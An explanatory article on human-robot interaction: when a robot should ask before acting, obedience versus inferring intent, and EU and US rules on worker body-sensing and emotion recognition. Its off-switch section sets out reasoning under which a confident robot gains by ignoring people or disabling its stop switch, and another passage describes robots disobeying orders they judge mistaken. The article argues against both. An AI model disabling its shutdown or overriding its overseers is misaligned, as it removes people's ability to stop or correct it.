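With these numbers, a single alarm from the face detector (first row) doesn't justify even a question. If the robot used the detector only while it was moving, an alarm would be right 41% of the time and a question would be worthwhile. This is one reason to combine a movement check with a question, as the robot arm that asked people before acting did.

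If the penalty for asking a question is more than about 6.7, asking is never the best choice. The robot should then act if p is above two-thirds and otherwise do nothing.

People sometimes answer incorrectly, which makes questions less useful. If a person is wrong 10% of the time, the range in which the robot should ask shrinks from 0.2–0.9 to about 0.36–0.84.

### Where the probability comes from

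The rule depends on an accurate estimate of p. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) tested whether vision-language models, which take in images and text, could provide one. They made a simulated robot arm fail for known reasons, such as a weak grip or a hidden object, and asked six models for the cause. Each model could then act on its diagnosis or ask a scripted stand-in for a person, which named the true cause 80% of the time.

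The models' confidence scores were useless as a guide. One model gave 50 out of 100 for every grasp failure, and another gave 100 even when it answered that the cause could not be determined. In three of the six combinations of model and failure that the researchers checked, the model chose "cannot be determined" 78% to 100% of the time when that option was last in the list of answers, but 0% to 6% of the time when it was first.

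The models also ignored the penalty for asking a question. A wrong repair added a penalty equal to 10 retries, and the researchers varied the penalty for asking from 1 to 10 retries. A model that was right about 32% of the time should have asked when the penalty for asking was below about 5.3 retries, and acted without asking otherwise. One model with that accuracy asked every time, whatever the penalty. Another model asked in only 19–29% of cases, even when the penalty was low.

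Pathak and Krishna conclude that engineers should base the decision on a model's measured accuracy, not its reported confidence. They tested fairly small open models, so the best current models may do better, but the advice is easy to follow. An engineer can record a few dozen readings and use the share that were correct as p. Because people differ, the robot would ideally have a separate figure for each person, which takes time to collect.

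Before interrupting anyone, the robot should also check its own sensors. In the same study, a simple classifier identified the causes of grasp failures with 99% accuracy from force readings, while the best one using camera images reached 55%. Four of the six vision-language models also beat simple guessing when given the force readings as text, though none did from images alone.

Questions did help. The four models with reported results found the right cause 70–81% of the time when they asked. But the stand-in had answered in the exact words of the listed options. Models had more trouble understanding the same information when it was phrased naturally, with remarks such as "it kept sliding right out of the fingers". One model fell from 79% to 54% and another from 77% to 48%.

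### What the simple rule leaves out

A worker may not mind one question but be fed up by the tenth. The rule treats each question as though it were the first. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that helps someone cook and asks a question when its uncertainty about the intended dish exceeds a threshold. The threshold is high just after a question and falls steadily to a minimum.

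Suppose the threshold starts at 90% of the maximum uncertainty and falls to 30% over ten turns. If two dishes are equally likely, uncertainty is at its maximum and the robot can ask again immediately. If one dish has a probability of 90%, uncertainty is 47% of the maximum and the robot has to wait eight turns. The method made significantly fewer mistakes than the alternatives in cooking tasks. However, the test for when to ask doesn't account for harm, so a 10% chance of bringing the wrong pasta counts the same as a 10% chance of bringing peanuts to someone with an allergy.

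Some of the simpler methods that *PACT* (2026) uses for comparison give the robot's language model a daily limit on questions and the number it has already asked. The limit protects the person from too many questions, but the robot may use them up before the most important one arises.

People may also answer late or not at all. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) points out that Horvitz's rule ignores this and the harm that waiting can cause. An unanswered question about a calendar does little harm, but a robot arm moving at 20 centimetres per second travels 40 centimetres in the two seconds someone takes to reply, so it should normally pause before it asks.

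Timing matters even when people do reply. Horvitz recommends delaying an interruption until the person can attend to it, and having the system do less when it is uncertain. When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week. Similarly, a robot that can't tell whether someone is afraid of it could slow down a little, which helps if they are and does little harm if they aren't.

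For acts that can't be undone, the rule requires more certainty than a robot can usually justify. If a mistake would ruin a part worth 1,000 on the same scale, the robot should act without asking only if p is above 0.998. To show with 95% confidence that its readings are wrong less than 0.2% of the time, it would need about 1,500 readings in a row without a mistake. It makes more sense to require confirmation before every irreversible act, however sure the robot seems.

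### Should a robot do what people say or what they want?

Once someone has given an order, the robot can either follow it literally or do what it thinks the person really wants. Milli and colleagues compared the two in a model where a person repeatedly gives orders and sometimes makes mistakes. The robot learns the person's weights from the orders and may disobey.

If its model is right, the best robot that infers what a person wants provably does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and it does better if the person ever makes mistakes. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but the more slowly it learns.

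The result can reverse when the robot's model lacks a feature. For example, a robot might have learned from many corrections that someone likes cups carried low, but today the person pushes the cup up. If they bumped the arm while reaching for a phone, the robot should lower the cup again. But if there is a vase in the way and the robot has no feature for vases, it will dismiss a valid correction as a slip. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots that lacked features sometimes did worse than robots that simply obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more often and still did better than robots that simply obeyed.

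The researchers suggest a test for missing features. The robot starts by obeying every order, and for each one it looks for weights that would make that order the best choice. With the right features, it will nearly always find such weights. If it often can't, it should keep obeying. In their simulations, ten orders were enough to make the test useful. They conclude that robots should err on the side of obedience while their models of people are still poor.

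With a physical correction, the robot can follow the push now by bending its path, and decide separately what to learn for later. Following the push protects a vase that may be in the way, and if the push was a slip, the cup travels too high only once. The robot should need much stronger evidence before it changes how it carries every cup from then on.

### Should a push to stop always work?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked when a robot whose only objective is to benefit a person would let that person switch it off. The robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

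Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. The person knows which it is.

| Robot's choice | Average value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Wait for a person who always decides correctly | 6 |
| Wait for a person who is wrong 30% of the time | 3 |
| Wait for a person who is wrong half the time | 1 |

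Waiting is valuable because the robot learns something from the person's decision. But the last row shows that a robot may expect to do better by ignoring someone it considers unreliable. And if the robot were certain that the plan was worth 10, waiting for a person who was wrong even 1% of the time would be worth only 9.9, so it would have a reason to disable the switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that, when people make mistakes, a robot leaves its off-switch working only if it is uncertain about what they want.

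This is a good argument for robots that track their uncertainty, but a stop function should not depend on what the robot infers. The robot may be certain because it is missing a feature or has a wrong model of the person, and those are the cases in which people most need to stop it. Its estimate of how reliable people are could be wrong for the same reasons.

The act, ask or ignore rule leads to the same conclusion. Suppose we give stopping in time to save someone's hand a value of 200, a needless stop that wastes a few seconds a penalty of 1, and a question a penalty of 2. Asking first is then never worthwhile, and the robot should stop if the chance that the push means "stop" is above about 0.5%. After stopping, it can work out whether the person wanted it to stop, change its route or do nothing, and it can wait for them before starting again.

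There are two fair objections to having the robot obey every stop command. First, a toddler or a passer-by could stop it for no good reason. At a workbench this only delays the work, though in a car on a motorway it could be dangerous. Second, standing still is not always safe. An arm that freezes while pressing someone's hand against a table will keep pressing, and one that goes limp may drop what it is carrying. Designers therefore have to decide in advance what "stop" means in each situation, such as backing off from a trapped hand or holding a heavy load in place. The robot may need its sensors to choose between these responses, but it shouldn't use them to decide whether the person meant the command.

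## When does reading a worker's body overstep?

Even if the sawing robot's fatigue index were exactly right, the robot could still learn things about the worker that have nothing to do with sawing. It could take over when the worker wants to carry on, or its records could reach a manager deciding whom to lay off. Better sensors would not prevent any of this, and would make some of it easier.

### Learning more than the task needs

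To decide when to take over, a robot needs about one number per muscle. An electrode that takes 1,000 readings a second produces 28.8 million in an eight-hour shift, and other software can use them for other purposes. *Occlusion-Robust Multimodal Emotion Recognition in VR* (2026) describes a system that recognises emotions from EMG and images of the face, and warns that such technology can reveal intimate psychological states without people's awareness. A shoulder muscle probably reveals less about emotion than a facial one, but an electrocardiogram sensor worn to help a robot estimate workload may also show an irregular heartbeat. A camera that tracks a person's skeleton to avoid collisions also collects data suitable for emotion recognition. *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition Under EU AI Act*, by the American privacy group EPIC, lists gait, stance and posture among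 the inputs to that technology.

Horiuchi (2026), in *Governing Mental-State Inference*, imagines an employer who receives a score that labels a job applicant emotionally unstable. In one version the score comes from a device that records neural signals, and in the other from the applicant's writing and old online posts. The applicant faces the same problem in both, though different laws may apply. Horiuchi therefore proposes that duties start when someone sets up a system to collect data for such a score, grow when the system produces the score, and grow again when anyone uses it. These duties would apply even if the score is wrong, because an employer can still act on it.

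### Protecting people against their wishes

A robot can also overstep by acting on a reading for the worker's own good. A worker can refuse a robot's suggestion about posture and stand as before, but a robot that responds to fatigue may take away the work. Someone paid by the piece loses money if the robot slows down whenever their fatigue index rises, and someone with two holes left to drill may prefer to finish and then rest.

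If only the tired worker is at risk, the robot can suggest a break and accept a refusal. If a colleague is standing under the panel that the worker and robot are lifting, the choice isn't the worker's alone, and the robot can reasonably decline to lift. The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, whose safety requirements Certifico reproduces, requires designers to avoid a machine-determined work rate. A robot that slows people down based on its own estimate of their fatigue also determines their rate, though the rule is easiest to apply to machines that hurry people.

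### Using the readings to rate people

Peternel and colleagues suggested that a factory could use their index to take workers off the line when their fatigue reaches a certain level. The same record would also show who tires first. Suppose two people each assemble 60 gearboxes a shift, with average fatigue indexes of 0.25 and 0.45. A manager who has to cut one job might choose the second person, even though both did the same amount of work and the second may just be older, smaller or recovering from an injury.

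The documented cases come from offices. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken data protection law by using AI to analyse the emotions of employees and customers from their voices. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the authority ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions and stressed that employees are vulnerable because of their subordinate position. Mondaq's *Analysis of Work-Related Stress Using AI* reports that Italy's authority warned in 2026 about software that estimates stress from employees' messages and offers employers a report on the whole group. The authority holds that employers may not access information about employees' emotional well-being.

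Neither case involved a robot or centered on a dismissal. They show that employers buy tools for reading people's states and that regulators object, but they are weak evidence of how often a factory would misuse a robot's records. The stronger reason for concern is that misuse would take little effort once the employer has the data.

Evidence on whether workers accept such monitoring is also limited. *My Boss the Computer* (2021) examines how future job seekers in different cultures view AI in recruitment and work monitoring, and calls the effect of emotion-sensing AI on individuals at work understudied. Job seekers' expectations may differ from how they would feel after a month in a sensor vest. Volunteers in robot experiments do wear the sensors, but they can leave, and no employer sees their data. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* (2025) warns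 that continuous monitoring through wearables may increase stress at work, in which case a stress monitor would partly measure stress it had caused.

### The case for monitoring

There are still good reasons to monitor workers' bodies. Strain can injure a muscle or joint over months, and a supervisor who checks only occasionally will miss most of it. According to OSHwiki, an online encyclopedia of workplace safety, collaborative robots reduce physical effort, and with it musculoskeletal disorders, stress and fatigue. A robot can give that help at the right moment only if it can estimate how the worker is doing.

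The case for reading a worker's body is stronger when danger is sudden. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (2025) describes a headband that uses brain signals to detect microsleeps, which are brief lapses into sleep, and immediately alerts the wearer. Asking the person is usually less intrusive, but someone who has fallen asleep can't answer or press a button. A driver who dozes off can also kill people who never agreed to the risk. Employers have a legal duty to protect their workers, and an employer who had a working alarm but didn't use it would struggle to justify that after an accident.

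Without measurements, employers rely on a supervisor's impression of who looks tired, and supervisors favour some workers over others. Measurements can also give workers evidence that the line runs too fast, for example if they show that everyone at one station is exhausted by eleven o'clock.

These arguments best support an alarm that goes straight to the wearer, and perhaps a summary for each station. They give much less support to a system that stores a month of someone's brain signals or shows a manager which workers are tired today.

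### What the EU bans

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies to companies that sell such systems and employers who use them. In its guidelines, the Commission interprets "workplace" to include factories and warehouses. The ban protects contractors, trainees and job applicants as well as employees. The guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*, so courts may read the Act differently.

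The Act's recitals, which explain the law but are not binding, give two main reasons for the ban. The science is doubtful, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. Workers also have less power than their employers, which makes it hard for them to object.

*Recital 18 Emotion recognition system* (ai-act-law.eu) lists emotions such as anger, satisfaction and contempt, and excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. It also excludes the mere detection of an obvious expression or gesture, such as a frown, unless a system uses it to infer an emotion. In the Commission's example, software that notices a smile is recognising emotion only once it concludes that the person is happy.

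The Commission applies the ban only to inferences from biometric data, which come from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Such data include body movements, heartbeats and brain signals, but not the content of written text. Under this interpretation, the ban would not have covered the Italian software that analysed messages, though national law restricted that software anyway.

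Lawyers disagree about whether the ban covers inferring intentions. Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers "emotions or intentions", but the ban mentions only emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that intentions seem to fall outside the ban. The Commission includes them to keep the ban consistent with the definition, and Freshfields, in *EU AI Act unpacked #25* (2025), and Wolters Kluwer agree.

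Recital 44, which gives the reasons for the ban, mentions intentions, though the Forum also argues that it doesn't. The text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 44* warns that systems inferring "emotions or intentions" may lead to discrimination. That helps the Commission, but a recital can't add words to an article, and the article's wording still favours the Forum.

### Three robots under the ban

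This dispute matters for a robot that learns from a push, because it is built to infer what someone wants. If the ban covers intentions, and the pressure of a hand counts as biometric data, then read literally it could forbid a factory robot from inferring that a worker wants the cup lower. That would be absurd, since the worker pushes the arm so that the robot will respond.

There are two ways to avoid this result. One is to follow the wording of the ban, which mentions only emotions. The other is that data counts as biometric only if it is personal data. A robot that stores "carry cups low at this bench" without recording who pushed it may hold no data about an identifiable person, but this doesn't help a robot that keeps a profile of each worker. A robot that classified hard pushes as anger would be inferring an emotion under any reading of the ban.

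Fatigue is simpler, because recital 18 excludes it from the definition. Bird & Bird's *AI & the Workplace* nevertheless treats detecting tired drivers as a use permitted under the safety exception, while the Commission places it outside the definition. A system that relies on the exception must be strictly necessary, and the employer may not reuse its data. Neither condition applies to a system outside the definition, although data protection law still does.

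A chest strap used lawfully to estimate physical fatigue could also become unlawful if a software update adds a stress score. Wolters Kluwer points out that the Act doesn't classify stress as either an emotion or a physical state, but infers from the Commission's guidelines that it counts as an emotion.

Reading disapproval from a face is the riskiest of the three. Disapproval is close to contempt and to a lack of satisfaction, and the Commission says that developers can't avoid the ban by calling an emotion an "attitude". The network from the bus game estimated from facial reactions how good or bad an event was for the viewer, and an employer would struggle to defend doing the same on a production line.

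The system that pauses and asks whether everything is going to plan is harder to judge. It never names an emotion, so its developers could argue that it only detects a change of expression. But they trained it to recognise reactions to errors, and the robot pauses because the person's face suggests they think something is wrong. According to Wolters Kluwer, EPIC has warned that developers may use the exclusion for obvious expressions as a loophole. A developer who wants certainty could let people report errors by voice or with a button, though some people won't bother.

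| | Does the ban apply? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from a push | Probably not | Classifying hard pushes as anger |
| Estimating fatigue from EMG | No | Using the same signal to estimate stress |
| Reading disapproval from a face | Probably | Detecting only a change of expression, then asking |

### Why the safety exception is narrow

Almost any employer could describe monitoring as concern for workers' health, so a broad exception would leave little of the ban. The Commission therefore limits "safety" to protecting life and health, which rules out preventing theft. "Medical" covers therapeutic uses of certified medical devices. The ban still applies to general stress monitoring and to software meant to detect burnout or depression. An employer who relies on the exception must show an explicit need, limit how long and how widely the system operates, and check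 whether a less intrusive method would work.

The Commission gives an example close to robotics. An employer may measure workers' stress or lack of concentration if either would pose a specific danger, for example when they work with dangerous machines or chemicals, but may not use the results to assess their performance. Wolters Kluwer thinks the exception might also cover stress and attention monitoring in construction and transport.

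Collaborative robots fit this example badly. Their designers limit speed and force so that a distracted person who walks into the arm will not be seriously hurt. The safer the robot, the harder it is for an employer to argue that the worker's state of mind creates a specific danger. The argument is stronger if the arm is holding a blade or a hot part, though a guard over the blade may be less intrusive than a camera on the worker's face.

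Another disagreement, over what counts as biometric data, could narrow the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) counts data as biometric only if they allow or confirm a person's unique identification. The Commission doesn't apply that condition to the ban, but the Future of Privacy Forum objects that recital 14 of the Act requires its definition to be read together with the GDPR's. If a court agreed with the Forum, the ban might not cover a system that reads faces but can't identify anyone. National law can be stricter than the Act, however, and the Commission notes that a country could even forbid medical uses of emotion recognition at work.

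### The wider rules in December 2026

An emotion recognition system that qualifies for the exception is still "high-risk" under the AI Act, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. Certain systems that evaluate workers or allocate tasks according to their behaviour or personal traits are also high-risk. A robot that gives the lightest jobs to the worker with the highest fatigue index might therefore be high-risk, even though fatigue isn't an emotion.

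Those duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, including emotion recognition and employment, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* confirms that the existing bans remain in force.

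The robot is regulated separately as a machine under the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency. The 2026 amendment took AI in machinery out of most of the AI Act's high-risk regime. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. According to Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a manufacturer should then need one conformity assessment instead of two.

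This could weaken workers' privacy. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* contrasts the Machinery Regulation's focus on health and safety with the AI Act's broader concern for human rights, so the effect on privacy depends largely on what the Commission carries over. The amendment also makes it unclear whether the ban still applies to high-risk AI in machinery, because "only" certain articles of the AI Act now apply to such AI, and Article 5, which contains the ban, is not among them. Lawmakers said the change was meant to avoid overlapping rules and did not mention the ban, so they probably did not mean to lift it for robots. The question would arise only for AI that counts as high-risk because of its role in the machine, which would normally exclude a face reader that only makes the robot more convenient.

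Data protection law limits some of what employers can do with bodily readings. The GDPR gives special protection to health data, and a named worker's fatigue record probably qualifies because it reveals their physical condition. The employer then needs a specific legal ground, such as a duty under employment law. Consent is a weak ground because it must be freely given, and a worker worried about their next shifts can hardly refuse. The GDPR also restricts using data for purposes incompatible with the original one, so an employer who collects readings to prevent injuries can't simply use them later to decide whom to dismiss.

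The United States has no general federal ban on inferring emotions at work. The Americans with Disabilities Act lets employers require employees to take medical exams only when the exams are job-related and consistent with business necessity, which may limit some uses of body sensors. Illinois requires companies to get a written release before collecting fingerprints, voiceprints or scans of the face or hand, and people can sue companies that don't. But an employer can make signing the release a condition of the job, and the Illinois law doesn't list muscle signals among the data it covers.

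California and Colorado protect neural data. Horiuchi explains that Colorado's definition includes measurements of the peripheral nervous system, the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, while California's excludes information inferred from non-neural sources. EMG might count as neural data, since nerves trigger the muscle activity it records. A robot's estimate of the same fatigue from cameras and a force sensor would fall outside such definitions. California's general privacy law covers people acting as employees, but Colorado's does not.

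### Reducing the intrusion

The simplest protection is to use a sensor that reveals less about the worker. A force sensor on the arm can sometimes replace electrodes on the skin, although it misses some kinds of effort. If a robot needs a body sensor, designers can restrict how the data is handled, though each restriction has a drawback.

An electrode sleeve could calculate the fatigue index itself and send the robot only an instruction to take more of the load, so the employer would never receive the muscle signals. But engineers would find it harder to discover that the sleeve works badly for, say, older workers, and would need volunteers to share their data. The sleeve could also still calculate a stress score, so someone has to check what its software calculates.

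Sending the employer only group averages protects workers' privacy less than it seems to. Suppose five people have an average index of 0.40. One of them takes a day off, the others' readings stay the same, and the average falls to 0.35. The manager can work out that the absent person's index was 5 × 0.40 − 4 × 0.35 = 0.6.

The sleeve could discard the raw signal within seconds and the index at the end of the shift, keeping only the worker's calibration. But then nobody could check after an accident whether the robot had taken over when it should have, and workers would lose the evidence that a station is too demanding. A short recording saved only after an accident would solve the first problem but not the second. Without a record of how often it had misread someone, the robot would also have to ask that person more questions.

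Horiuchi observes that a right to refuse monitoring has little value if refusing brings a substantial disadvantage or there is no equivalent alternative. The robot therefore has to work acceptably without the sensor, for example with a help button and regular breaks, and the employer has to pay for any lost output. If only a few people opt out, managers may assume they have something to hide, so the system should not show who opted out. For work that could kill someone else, an employer may need to offer a different job at the same pay instead of the same job without monitoring.

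Workers who can see their own readings can spot mistakes and challenge decisions. They may also misinterpret the readings, because the sawing study's index doesn't show how far someone is from their limit, so the display needs to explain the number. Some workers will change how they work to keep the index down, which makes it less accurate. If the readings are on a worker's phone, a manager can ask to see them, so the employer's rules need to forbid managers from asking as well as from looking.
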